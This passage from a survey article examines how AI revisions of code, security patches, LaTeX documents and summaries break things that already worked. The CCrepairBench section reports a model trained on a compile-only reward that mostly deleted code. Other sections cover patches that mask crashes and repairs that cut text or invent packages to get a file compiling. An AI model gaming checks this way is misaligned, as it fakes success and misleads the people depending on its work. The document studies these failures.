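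Size alone is a poor guide to whether a fix changes too much. Goel and colleagues tested how well different measures identify code in functions that the developers' fix had left unchanged. Undoing a block and rerunning the tests ranked such code above other code 72% of the time. Ranking by block size did so 48% of the time, about as well as guessing. FrontierCode's limits may work better because a maintainer sets them for each task. But a limit on files or functions would not catch the extra guards in RegressionBug-101, which are all in one function.

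Some of FrontierCode's criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. So the best models at the time were still far from meeting the maintainers' standards, but the scores don't measure how often they damaged working code.

A patch can score zero even if it behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

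## Security patches that disrupt working systems

A security patch has to remove a weakness and leave the system able to do its job. Suppose a club's website shows members' names exactly as they typed them. Someone who registers as `<b>Ana</b>` appears in bold, because browsers read `<b>` as a formatting instruction. Bold type is harmless, but an attacker could use the same gap to insert a script that runs in other members' browsers. A programmer closes the gap with a login check that accepts only names made of the letters A to Z and spaces, which also locks out members whose names contain accents or hyphens. A less disruptive patch would accept every name and have the browser show the symbols as plain text.

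| Name | Before the patch | With the stricter check | With symbols as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva | works | works | works |
| `<b>Ana</b>` | changes the page | cannot log in | works, without bold |
| O'Brien | works | cannot log in | works |
| Zoë | works | cannot log in | works |

Both patches stop the attack, but the check also locks out legitimate users such as O'Brien and Zoë. If the site's only test account belongs to Ana Silva, whose name has no apostrophe or accented letter, the tests pass with either patch.

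*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes an official patch that was meant to let people open only their own appointments but locks some of them out. The patch looks for the appointment in a list and returns its position, which is 0 for the first entry because programs count from 0. The next step treats 0 as "no", so the rightful owner can't open the first appointment in the list. Some model-written patches for the same weakness avoided this fault.

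### Patches that only stop the attack

The obvious way to test a security patch is to repeat the attack. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, includes a patch that passes this test but disrupts normal logins. The software stored the results of recent password checks, and an attacker could plant a false result with a specially chosen username and password. A model stopped the attack by removing the password from the label under which the software stored each result. The patched software then failed the project's own tests.

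In *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python projects, 119 patches stopped the attack, but 15 of them (12.6%) left the project's functional tests failing. Most of the 15 came from agents that had made larger edits. Inspecting patches by hand can reveal more breakage. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports an audit of 51 patches that had blocked a repeat of the attack, of which 17 (33%) broke something the program was supposed to do. The two studies used different repair systems and different flaws, so the gap between their rates is weak evidence of the value of inspection.

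Good functional tests seem to matter a great deal for catching wrong patches. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that competed in the final of AIxCC, a US government contest. For flaws the organisers had planted, only 1 of 33 seemingly successful patches was wrong. For other flaws, which had no well-designed functional tests, 10 of 14 were wrong. A wrong patch may simply leave the flaw in place, so these figures don't show how often patches broke something else. One wrong patch caught the error at the top of the program and returned an empty result, which hid the crash without repairing its cause.

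Even the attack test can be too easy to pass. *P2Patch* (2026) points out that one attack doesn't cover similar inputs or other routes to the same flaw, and that repair systems often use the same attack both to guide the patch and to judge it. The paper's system looks for a new attack that works against the patched program.

*DeepDiff* (2026) sets a rule for comparing a program before and after a patch. The two versions must behave differently on the input that triggers the flaw, and the same on every other input that the old version handled without crashing. One incorrect patch in the paper prevents a crash and passes all the developers' tests, but stops the program from working for any valid name. The comparison exposes this damage because the old version handled those names correctly.

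The rule works for flaws that crash a program. The old version of the club's website accepted `<b>Ana</b>` without crashing, so someone would still have to decide which names count as attacks.

### How CodeMender checks its patches

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that finds the causes of security flaws and writes patches for them. According to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), the agent can check code by analysing it without running it, feeding the program many generated inputs, comparing the behaviour of the old and new versions, and using solvers to test whether some condition can ever fail.

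A language model then compares the original and modified code to check for regressions, and the agent revises the patch if necessary. In one example, the agent rewrote a function to make it safer, and a model acting as judge checked whether it still did the same job. When the judge found a failure, the agent corrected the code. The system passes on only patches that appear to fix the cause, work correctly, cause no regressions and follow the project's style. Human researchers review every patch before submitting it to a project.

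The main published evidence is that open-source projects had accepted 72 of these fixes within six months, including some for projects with up to 4.5 million lines of code. This shows that the agent and its human reviewers can together produce patches that maintainers want. But the announcement doesn't report how many patches the reviewers or maintainers rejected, or whether any of the 72 later caused problems, so it doesn't show how often the patches break working code. It also doesn't report how often the regression-checking model flags sound patches, a common fault among the code reviewers discussed earlier.

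Popa and Flynn promised technical papers with further results. Google Cloud has since offered CodeMender to companies and quotes customers who praise its speed and thoroughness, but their praise doesn't show how many regressions its patches cause.

### New weaknesses from fixing a reported problem

A revision can also open a new security hole while keeping every function working, and functional tests rarely reveal such holes. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, looked for them in patches for SWE-bench problems, most of which had nothing to do with security.

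The researchers ran three security scanners on each changed file before and after the patch. They kept only files in which at least two scanners reported something new, and one researcher then inspected each finding by hand. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 nano worked alone, while the last four systems in the table are agents.

| Source of the patches | Problems in the set | New weaknesses | Problems affected |
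|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21,294 | 135 | 131 (0.62%) |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 (0.06%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 (0.13%) |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 (0.09%) |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 (0.48%) |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 (0.17%) |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 (0.13%) |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 (0.09%) |

Llama clearly did worse than the developers. In one case, when asked to improve how a project hashes stored passwords, it added a method based on SHA-256, which makes passwords easier to guess than the Argon2 method the project already had. Llama also had to output whole files, which gave it more opportunity to change sound code than a short list of edits would have.

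The numbers are too small to distinguish GPT-5.4 nano and three of the agents from the developers. OpenHands produced 22 times as many weaknesses as the developers, but 35 of its 44 came from three problems. Its patch for one of those problems was more than 500,000 lines long.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Requiring two scanners to agree must miss some weaknesses, while the inspection assumed that attackers could reach any function containing a finding. The counts also include weaknesses in entirely new code, which don't always damage something that was sound.

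### Losing security checks over several rounds

Sajadi and colleagues examined one patch per problem. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed up to five rounds of repair to code in Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and access rights. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote a first version for each of 458 tasks, and automatic tools checked it for syntax errors and violations of a list of security rules. The model then received the errors and rewrote the code. With different prompts and settings, this produced 5,968 sequences of versions.

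In 13.8% of the sequences, at least one security rule passed in one version and failed in the next. A stricter count gives only 3.3%. The two differ because one rule can apply to several parts of the same file:

| Storage areas with encryption, before | After | Looser count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A only | loss | no loss |
| A and B | A only | loss | no loss |
| A and B | neither | loss | loss |

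The looser count includes a loss in the first row although nothing changed, because the rule passed for A before and failed for B afterwards. The stricter count misses the real loss in the second row. Agyekum and Santos treat 3.3% as the defensible figure, but the true share probably lies between the two.

Both percentages include sequences with nothing to compare, such as those that ended because the first version passed every check. Among revisions where the scanner could read both versions, 24.8% lost a check by the looser count and 5.2% by the stricter one. About 37% of the losses in the looser count disappeared in a later round.

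Earlier studies of this kind of repair reported the best result so far, which can never fall and so hides any losses. Agyekum and Santos also report the actual average pass rate, which rose from 73.2% in the first versions to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Some of this dip may occur because sequences drop out once they pass every check, leaving the harder ones.

Revisions that stopped passing a check, by the looser count, changed 140 lines on average, and in 79% of them the model had added or removed whole blocks of the configuration. The other revisions changed 54 lines on average. Agyekum and Santos suggest locking the parts that already pass, but they haven't tested this.

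### General requests to improve the code

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested requests to "improve" a program that named no particular flaw to remove. They started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. Nobody corrected the code between rounds. After each round, the researchers looked for weaknesses with scanners and by hand.

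| Request | Weaknesses found | Critical | Average per program over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 15.8 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 | 12.4 |
| Improve it, with no further detail | 67 | 14 | 6.7 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | 3.8 |

Versions averaged 2.1 weaknesses in the earliest rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Some of these weaknesses were clearly collateral regressions. When asked to make one program more efficient, the model removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory. When asked just to improve another, it shortened the database queries by removing the safeguard that separates a user's input from the commands. The total for new features is harder to interpret, because a flaw in a new login method doesn't necessarily damage the old one.

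The requests for better security didn't name a flaw either, and the starting code had none that anyone knew of, so they resemble the false alarms in code review more than the scanner reports that Agyekum and Santos used. The code became more secure overall in 27% of these rounds, mostly early on, but later rounds added subtler weaknesses. The model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which followed 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o, also found a 28.6% rate of security loss when the model was explicitly told to strengthen security.

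Shukla and colleagues report in their abstract a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline is unclear, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero known vulnerabilities. Agyekum and Santos describe their 13.8% as lower, but it is a share of sequences, while the 37.6% is growth in the number of flaws.

The studies suggest that open-ended requests are riskier than requests to fix a named problem, but they can't establish this because they differ in other ways. Shukla and colleagues used security-critical programs, ran ten rounds and searched for a broader range of weaknesses than Sajadi and colleagues, and any of these would raise the number found. GPT-4o is also much less capable than the models of late 2026.

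### The outages of November 2026

In autumn 2026, many organisations had to hurry to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of them back to a security audit in 2024. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly, partly because the maintainers feared it would break existing programs or give attackers new ways to overload servers. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made the work more urgent, and PHP issued a security release on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

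The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of outages that occurred the following month. The table lists five of them.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | email and workplace tools failed worldwide | defect in an earlier network fix |
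| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | payments were late | software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | the App Store and other services failed | internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | a classified internal network went offline | maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to flaws found with AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems "to not come back up". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation, though the NSA mentioned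 only "scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days.

Later findings point to a different cause for Microsoft's outage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect had been present since July. According to Microsoft's incident report (2026), the defect froze servers only when maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak, all at the same time. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs, which may be why tests missed the problem. This looks like a collateral regression from a fix, but Microsoft hasn't said whether the fix was related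 to security. It did say that AI had not caused the outage.

If Clayton is right, the NSA outage shows that an urgent patch can disable an important system even when the operator has every reason to be careful. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to count the PHP updates that went smoothly too. The reports don't explain why the systems failed to restart. The patch may have contained a fault, or software on the network may have relied on behaviour that the patch changed. The restart may also have exposed an older problem that the patch didn't cause. AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but none of these reports attributes the patch to a model.

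## Repairing document source until it compiles

Some documents, like programs, can fail to run. Scientists often write papers in LaTeX, a language that mixes the text with commands such as `\textbf{...}` for bold type. Typst is a newer language for the same purpose, and Markdown is a simpler one, common in software documentation. In all three, the author writes source text, and a program *compiles* it, which means turning it into a PDF or a web page. Tectonic, for example, compiles LaTeX files into PDFs. This LaTeX file will not compile:

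```
\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
The trial enrolled 40 patients.
\textbf{Two patients withdrew early.
The drug lowered blood pressure.
\end{document}
```

The brace before "Two" never closes, so LaTeX treats everything after it as bold text, including the command that ends the document. LaTeX reaches the end of the file without finding a closing brace and stops with an error. Adding `}` after "early." repairs the file. Deleting the whole line also makes it compile, but readers of the PDF never learn that two patients withdrew.

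People sometimes cut text to find a compilation error. *Fixing LaTeX errors*, a help page from the online LaTeX editor Overleaf, suggests ending the document earlier and earlier until it compiles, which shows that the error is in the part just cut. The author then puts the text back. A model whose only task is to make the file compile can succeed without restoring it.

Training can reinforce this shortcut. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to repair C++ programs that did not compile. When the model was rewarded only for compiling, 97.0% of its repairs compiled, but a judge model classed only 0.9% as genuine fixes. In 96% of the repairs that compiled, the model had simply deleted code. When only genuine fixes earned a reward, 81.9% of repairs compiled and 70.8% were genuine. The judge agreed only moderately with human experts, who also agreed only moderately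 with each other, but judging errors could hardly explain a gap that large.

### Two checks on each repair

*TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) measured how much text is lost when models repair whole documents. Venkateshmurthy used 168 real LaTeX errors, mostly from a question-and-answer site, to design a program that inserts similar faults, for instance by removing a closing brace or the line that loads a needed package. The program produced 10,437 faulty files from 743 real documents in LaTeX, Typst and Markdown.

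Seven models received these files and had one attempt at each. The prompt stated that the file did not compile but gave no error message. The instructions were to return the full corrected source, change only what was necessary, and "Preserve all content".

The first check is whether the repaired file compiles, which serves as the target test. The second compares the text of the repaired document with that of the original, before the fault was inserted. For LaTeX and Typst, a program extracts the words from both PDFs and computes

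score = 2 × shared words / (words in original + words in repair)

The shared words are the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Without its page number, the original of the example has 14 words. All four repairs in the table compile.

| Repair | Words left | Shared words | Score |
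|---|---|---|---|
| adds the missing brace | 14 | 14 | 28/28 = 1.00 |
| removes `\textbf{` | 14 | 14 | 28/28 = 1.00 |
| adds the brace but changes 40 to 400 | 14 | 13 | 26/28 = 0.93 |
| deletes the faulty line | 10 | 10 | 20/24 = 0.83 |

The second repair loses the bold type, but this does not affect its score. The third scores higher than the fourth because it changes only one word, although its incorrect number of patients may be the worse mistake.

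Neither check is enough by itself. A similarity score alone can give a high score to a reviser that changes nothing. In a test of security repairs, *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found that an unchanged copy of the vulnerable code scored higher on similarity than every model's repairs. *TeXFix-Bench* largely avoids this problem by computing the text match only for repairs that compile.

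### How much text the repairs lost

Depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of the compiling repairs scored below 0.95. The median was 1.0 for every model, so at least half of each model's repairs kept the text essentially intact, while a minority changed a lot of it. From the mean scores alone, which were between 0.955 and 0.971, a reader could wrongly conclude that every repair loses a little.

These figures leave out the 3.7% of answers that matched the original file exactly. Including them would lower the share of damaging repairs slightly.

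A threshold of 0.95 is lenient towards deletions. A repair that only deletes a share *d* of the words scores 2(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*), which falls below 0.95 only when *d* exceeds 9.5%. A model could delete 285 words from a 3,000-word paper and stay above the threshold. Deleting only the sentence about the two patients from a paper of that length would give a score of 0.999.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold.

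| Threshold | Deletion needed to fall below it | Repairs below it, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | more than 18.2% of the words | 8.1–11.9% |
| 0.95 | more than 9.5% | 13.6–18.5% |
| 0.99 | more than 2.0% | 26.9–35.5% |

The stricter threshold roughly doubles the share of repairs that count as damaged, but the comparison between models barely changes. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest share at all three thresholds, and Grok-4.3, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the lowest.

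Models seem prone to rewriting the source when they repair certain faults. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 77.8% of the LaTeX files with a missing package line to compile but restored the original file exactly in only 5.6% of cases. Venkateshmurthy reports that models often invented a substitute package or deleted the text that depended on the missing one. A repair can be good without matching the original, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure damage.

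### Do models that compile more preserve less?

The compile rates below cover the 6,613 files that all seven models attempted. The text-match scores cover every compiling repair that could receive one.

| Model | Compiled, of all files | Compiled, of answers received | Mean text match | Below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.966 | 13.6% |
| Codestral | 77.5% | 77.6% | 0.964 | 16.1% |
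| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.4% | 77.6% | 0.955 | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.0% | 82.8% | 0.962 | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.8% | 86.9% | 0.965 | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.9% | 93.8% | 0.958 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 56.7% | 94.4% | 0.971 | 13.9% |

Venkateshmurthy emphasises that the models rank differently on compile rate and text match. Qwen has the lowest compile rate but the highest mean text match, while Llama ranks third on compile rate and last on text match. Venkateshmurthy concludes that ranking models by compile rate alone rewards aggressive rewriting.

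The table doesn't support that conclusion. Qwen ranks last because 40% of its answers were empty or hit a length limit. It has the highest compile rate when only usable answers are counted. By this measure, the four models with the highest compile rates also have the smallest shares of repairs below 0.95. GLM fits this pattern less well on the mean, where it ranks second from last.

Combining the content check with the compile check lowers every model's result but doesn't change their order either, so someone choosing among these seven would make the same choice without the content check. Multiplying each model's compile rate on all files by its share of repairs with a text-match score of at least 0.95 gives about 73% for Grok, 65% for Codestral, 63% for Llama and 49% for Qwen, with the other three in between and in the same order as before. This assumes that repairs without a text-match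 score did as well as the rest.

The length limit also distorts the compile rates. Venkateshmurthy reran 1,947 of the 2,258 cut-off answers at four times the limit, and 77% of those compiled. On the full set of files, this would raise Qwen's compile rate from 56.1% to at least 62.7%, and perhaps to about 67%, still well behind Grok's. The paper gives no text-match scores for the reruns. Answers that hit the limit tend to come from long documents, where a model has more text to lose, so Qwen's high text match may partly reflect an easier set of files.

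### False alarms and missed damage

Some low scores do not reflect real damage. For Markdown, the check compares web pages instead of PDFs, and models often reformat the files. The mean score for Markdown is 0.847, compared with 0.975 for LaTeX and 0.970 for Typst. Across all models and formats, 15.3% of repairs scored below 0.95, but when the paper groups repairs by the difficulty of the fault, the worst group has 13.5% below 0.95. Both figures can be right only if the grouping leaves out some files, presumably the Markdown ones, so the share for LaTeX and Typst is probably no higher than 13.5%. A change of font can also cause a false alarm, because some fonts join letters such as "f" and "i" into one character, which the check treats as a different spelling.

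The text match cannot detect a lost figure, a table that runs off the page or missing bold type. *PaperFit* (2026) addresses such problems in papers that already compile. Its agent looks at images of the finished pages, and its test set covers 13 kinds of layout defect.

Another 14.3% of the repairs eligible for the text match received no score because the original PDF contained no text. Nearly all of these were Typst templates, which define a style for other documents but print nothing themselves. They make up about half of the Typst repairs, and the results provide little evidence about damage to templates.

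The inserted faults are probably easier to repair than real ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 81.3% of a sample of files with inserted faults to compile, but only 67.0% of 88 files with real errors. The benchmark also excludes errors that require changes in several places, which made up 29% of the real crashes that Venkateshmurthy collected. Repairing real errors may also lose more text, since 13.5% of repairs to the benchmark's hardest group of faults had text-match scores below 0.95, compared with 10.4% for the easiest group. The paper doesn't report these scores for repairs of real errors.

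Withholding the error message probably had the opposite effect. Venkateshmurthy expects more files to compile when models can read the message, which would often also show them where to edit. Overleaf's *Error Assist* sends OpenAI the full error message and the relevant lines, then asks the user to approve the proposed change. A tool that replaces a few lines can't drop a paragraph elsewhere, whereas the models in *TeXFix-Bench* had to reproduce the whole document. Telling them to preserve everything may not be enough, since *LaTeXBench* found that models were good at spotting planted LaTeX faults but notably worse at making only the requested edit.

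The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to everyday editing tools. Compiling is still weak evidence of a good repair, because false alarms from Markdown and fonts are unlikely to account for all the low scores, and the lenient threshold misses many smaller losses. Llama's last place on preserving text is also fairly secure, since Llama ranks last at every threshold and on the mean.

### Checking citations and numbers as well

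An author repairing a paper usually has no intact copy to compare it with, unless an earlier version compiled. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the last version that compiled, limits each edit to 40 neighbouring lines, and accepts an edit only if it passes two checks. The first check searches the compiler's log for serious errors, because a common LaTeX program can produce a PDF even after a syntax error. The second check requires every citation to be in the bibliography or already in the document, and every experimental result to appear in a log of the experiments.

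Yang wrote a script to repair a fault in a short article and also change "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence. All 192 resulting files compiled, which shows that a compile check misses such damage. The test doesn't measure how often models cause it, because the script made the change every time.

Yang also had two models propose the edits. The sentence about the 12 layers changed in 8 of the 144 accepted edits by Qwen3.7-plus and 14 of the 168 by Kimi K2.6. Each count equals that model's number of failed repairs for one fault, a stray dollar sign, which marks the start of mathematics in LaTeX. In the failures that Yang describes, the models kept the number 12 but set it as mathematics, so probably none of these edits changed a fact. But the articles were only a few lines long, and Yang works for the company whose writing tool uses the method.

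A false statement can also pass the second check. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one from the article's bibliography. The edit passed both checks, but the new citation was for a different claim.

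## Summaries and exam questions rated on several qualities

A text match shows how many words a revision lost, but not whether they mattered. For summaries, researchers can get closer to an answer by rating several qualities separately. Three common ones are *faithfulness* (the summary is true to its source), *completeness* (it includes the source's main points) and *conciseness* (it leaves out the rest). One way to score them starts from a list of the source's key facts:

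- faithfulness = sentences without a factual error / all sentences
- completeness = key facts in the summary / all key facts
- conciseness = sentences with at least one key fact / all sentences

Suppose a news article has five key facts: a town closed its bridge on Monday, inspectors had found cracks, a free ferry is running, repairs will cost £2 million, and they will last until June. The article also mentions that the county will pay. A model summarises it like this:

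> The town closed its bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks, and a free ferry is running instead. The repairs will cost £2 million and last until June, and the state will pay.

A critic points out that the county is paying, not the state. The reviser can change one word or delete the second sentence.

| Version | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
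| Draft | 1/2 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 83% |
| "state" changed to "county" | 2/2 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 100% |
| Second sentence deleted | 1/1 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% | 1/1 = 100% | 87% |

The deletion removes one false detail and two key facts. The average still rises, and someone who checked only faithfulness would see no difference between the two revisions.

### Feedback on one quality at a time

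*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested how revisions aimed at one of these qualities affect the other two. Nine systems wrote the draft summaries, which covered texts from nine subject areas. For each draft, an automatic evaluator called FineSurE, running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, listed the sentences with factual errors, the missing key facts, and the sentences without any key fact. The lists contained no explanations or suggested wording, so the reviser, also Llama-3.1-8B, had to work out what was wrong and rewrite the summary.

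The researchers gave the reviser this feedback in several ways:

- **One quality only.** The reviser saw one of the three lists.
- **In sequence.** It revised three times, for faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. In one version each revision began in a fresh conversation, and in another the model could see its earlier work.
- **All at once.** It saw all three lists in a single prompt.
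- **ReFeed.** It saw all three lists after special training.

FineSurE, this time running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the drafts (p < 0.05).

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (drafts) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7* | 45.9 | 80.4* | 69.0* |
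| Completeness only | 80.4* | 62.0* | 79.0* | 73.8* |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2* | 86.3* | 69.1* |
| In sequence, fresh conversations | 78.4* | 51.5* | 84.8* | 71.6* |
| In sequence, one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2* | 80.0* | 70.7* |
| All at once | 80.1* | 56.0* | 83.6* | 73.2* |
| ReFeed | 82.7* | 60.0* | 83.4* | 75.3* |

Feedback on conciseness alone raised conciseness by 9.9 points and the average by 2.2, while the other two qualities fell. Only the fall in completeness is significant, so the 1.3-point drop in faithfulness could be chance. (The asterisk on the 0.4-point gain in faithfulness is odd, since larger changes in the same column have none.)

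Incorrect feedback probably caused some of the loss of facts. If the evaluator misses a key fact in a sentence, it lists that sentence as padding, and a reviser that follows the feedback deletes it. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B produced the lists, conciseness feedback no longer lowered faithfulness, which was 78.9. Completeness still fell significantly, to 45.5, so better feedback prevented only part of the damage.

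Yun and colleagues conclude that focusing on one quality compromises others, but their results support this only for conciseness. Feedback on faithfulness alone lowered completeness by half a point, which is not significant, and feedback on completeness alone raised all three qualities.

That last result is less surprising given that the drafts contained fewer than half of the key facts, which left plenty of room to improve. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between completeness and conciseness in a collection of 13,348 summaries, but it measured this among summaries that already scored high on both. There, each extra point of completeness went with a loss of 1 to 1.8 points of conciseness, depending on the evaluator.

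The scoring formulas also contribute to the gains. If one of a summary's four sentences is false, its faithfulness is 75%. Adding a true sentence raises it to 80%, although the false one is still there. Conciseness rises in the same way when the new sentence contains a key fact. The formulas probably don't explain all of the gains, because G-Eval, an evaluator that has a model give a rating from 1 to 5 instead of counting sentences, also showed gains in all three qualities.

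### Correcting errors by removing content

DCR and ACUEval, two methods from 2024, revise summaries only to make them more faithful. Yun and colleagues ran both with the same small model. DCR raised faithfulness from 78.0 to 81.2 but lowered completeness from 46.4 to 42.8. ACUEval raised faithfulness to 80.8 but lowered completeness to 43.8. All four changes are significant. ACUEval also made the summaries significantly more concise (81.9), while DCR hardly changed their conciseness (76.7). DCR's average across the three scores therefore stayed at 66.9.

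Deleting a sentence, as in the bridge example, can cause such a loss, but a reviser can also correct errors without removing content. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025), GPT-4 corrected factual errors in summaries, and people rated the results. The average rating for consistency with the source rose from 3.47 to 3.73, and for relevance from 3.55 to 3.83. A stronger reviser may be better at replacing only the wrong words and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, though the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

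### Other graders and newer evidence

FineSurE supplied both the feedback and the scores in the *ReFeed* experiment, so the reviser in effect received a list of what would be graded. This favours every method that follows the feedback closely. The researchers therefore also graded the revisions in two other ways. The table shows how feedback on conciseness alone changed the other two qualities.

| Grader | Change in faithfulness | Change in completeness |
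|---|---|---|
| FineSurE with GPT-4o | −1.3 | −2.2* |
| FineSurE with Llama-3.1-70B | +1.9* | −2.7* |
| G-Eval (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.20 | −0.07* |

All three graders found a loss of completeness, but only one found a loss of faithfulness.

Three postgraduates also rated revisions for 15% of the documents, excluding those that targeted a single quality. By their ratings, ReFeed improved all three qualities by 8 to 11 points. For revision in sequence within one conversation, the paper lists a 2.4-point gain in conciseness next to scores that show a small regression, from 80.6 to 79.3. The 2.4 is the rise in the average, which someone probably copied into the wrong column.

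Every method in the main comparison used a 2024 model with only 8 billion parameters, and current models may lose less. The closest newer evidence comes from *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its evaluator measures coverage by writing questions about the source and counting how many the summary answers. It measures consistency by writing questions about the summary and comparing the answers with the source. The reviser receives the unanswered questions and the wrong facts, with the correct answers.

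For initially poor summaries, the reported gains were up to 83.72% in coverage and up to 47.42% in consistency. These are the largest gains, so they don't show how often one quality fell while the other rose. Poor drafts also have the most room to improve, so they are a weak test of whether revision damages what was already sound.

### How the order of feedback matters

In the *ReFeed* experiment, the result of revising for one quality at a time depended on the order. With fresh conversations and the better feedback, completeness reached 63.2 when the last revision was for completeness, but only 55.3 when it was for conciseness. A final pass for conciseness probably cuts some of the facts that an earlier pass added.

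Yun and colleagues suspect that the last quality generally has too much influence, but their figures show this clearly only for completeness. Faithfulness scored slightly lower when it came last (80.9) than when completeness did (81.1).

Letting the model see its earlier revisions reduced the gap between the best and worst completeness scores from 7.9 points to 4.8. Giving all the feedback at once reduced it to 1.5, and ReFeed reduced it to 0.5.

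ReFeed's training aimed to teach the model to notice when one fix would spoil another:

1. Thirteen models summarised 200 documents from each of seven collections, and FineSurE listed the flaws in each summary.
2. A larger model, QwQ-32B-preview, revised the summaries. It also saw the best of the 13 summaries of the same document. Its instructions were to consider all three qualities together, to backtrack when they conflicted, and to question feedback that looked wrong.
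3. The researchers kept a revision only if it had no factual errors, scored at least 50% on completeness and conciseness, and beat the draft on all three qualities.
4. Llama-3.1-8B learned from the 7,713 remaining examples, which included the larger model's reasoning. The three kinds of feedback appeared in random order, and the best summary was no longer visible.

Improving everything at once is evidently hard, since only about 42% of the correctly formatted revisions passed the third step even though the larger model had a good summary to imitate.

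ReFeed scored 2.6 points higher on faithfulness and 4.0 higher on completeness than the untrained model that received all the feedback at once, but 0.2 lower on conciseness. The random order seems to have helped, because without it the gap in completeness between different orders grew from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The effect of the reasoning is harder to judge. On a separate composite scale, which doesn't match the averages above, the untrained model scored 57.0 with the better feedback. Training on about 4,000 examples of ReFeed's reasoning gave 57.1, and about 8,000 gave 57.8. Training on 4,000 examples of plainer reasoning lowered the score to 55.3. But the model that wrote the plainer examples had not seen the best summaries, so the two sets of examples differed in more than their style of reasoning.

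### Exam questions checked against 19 rules

Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness leave out many other possible flaws, such as bad grammar or poorly ordered ideas. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer list for multiple-choice questions, made up of 19 rules that educators use to judge exam questions. For example, a question should have exactly one best answer, its wrong options should be plausible, all options should fit the question grammatically, and none should stand out by its length. Language models check each rule separately.

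The researchers gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and told them which rules each question broke. The models rewrote the questions to fix these faults. The judges then rechecked all 19 rules, including those the original question had satisfied.

| Reviser | Broke two or more rules before | Broke two or more rules after | Broke no rules after | Broke at least one new rule |
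|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
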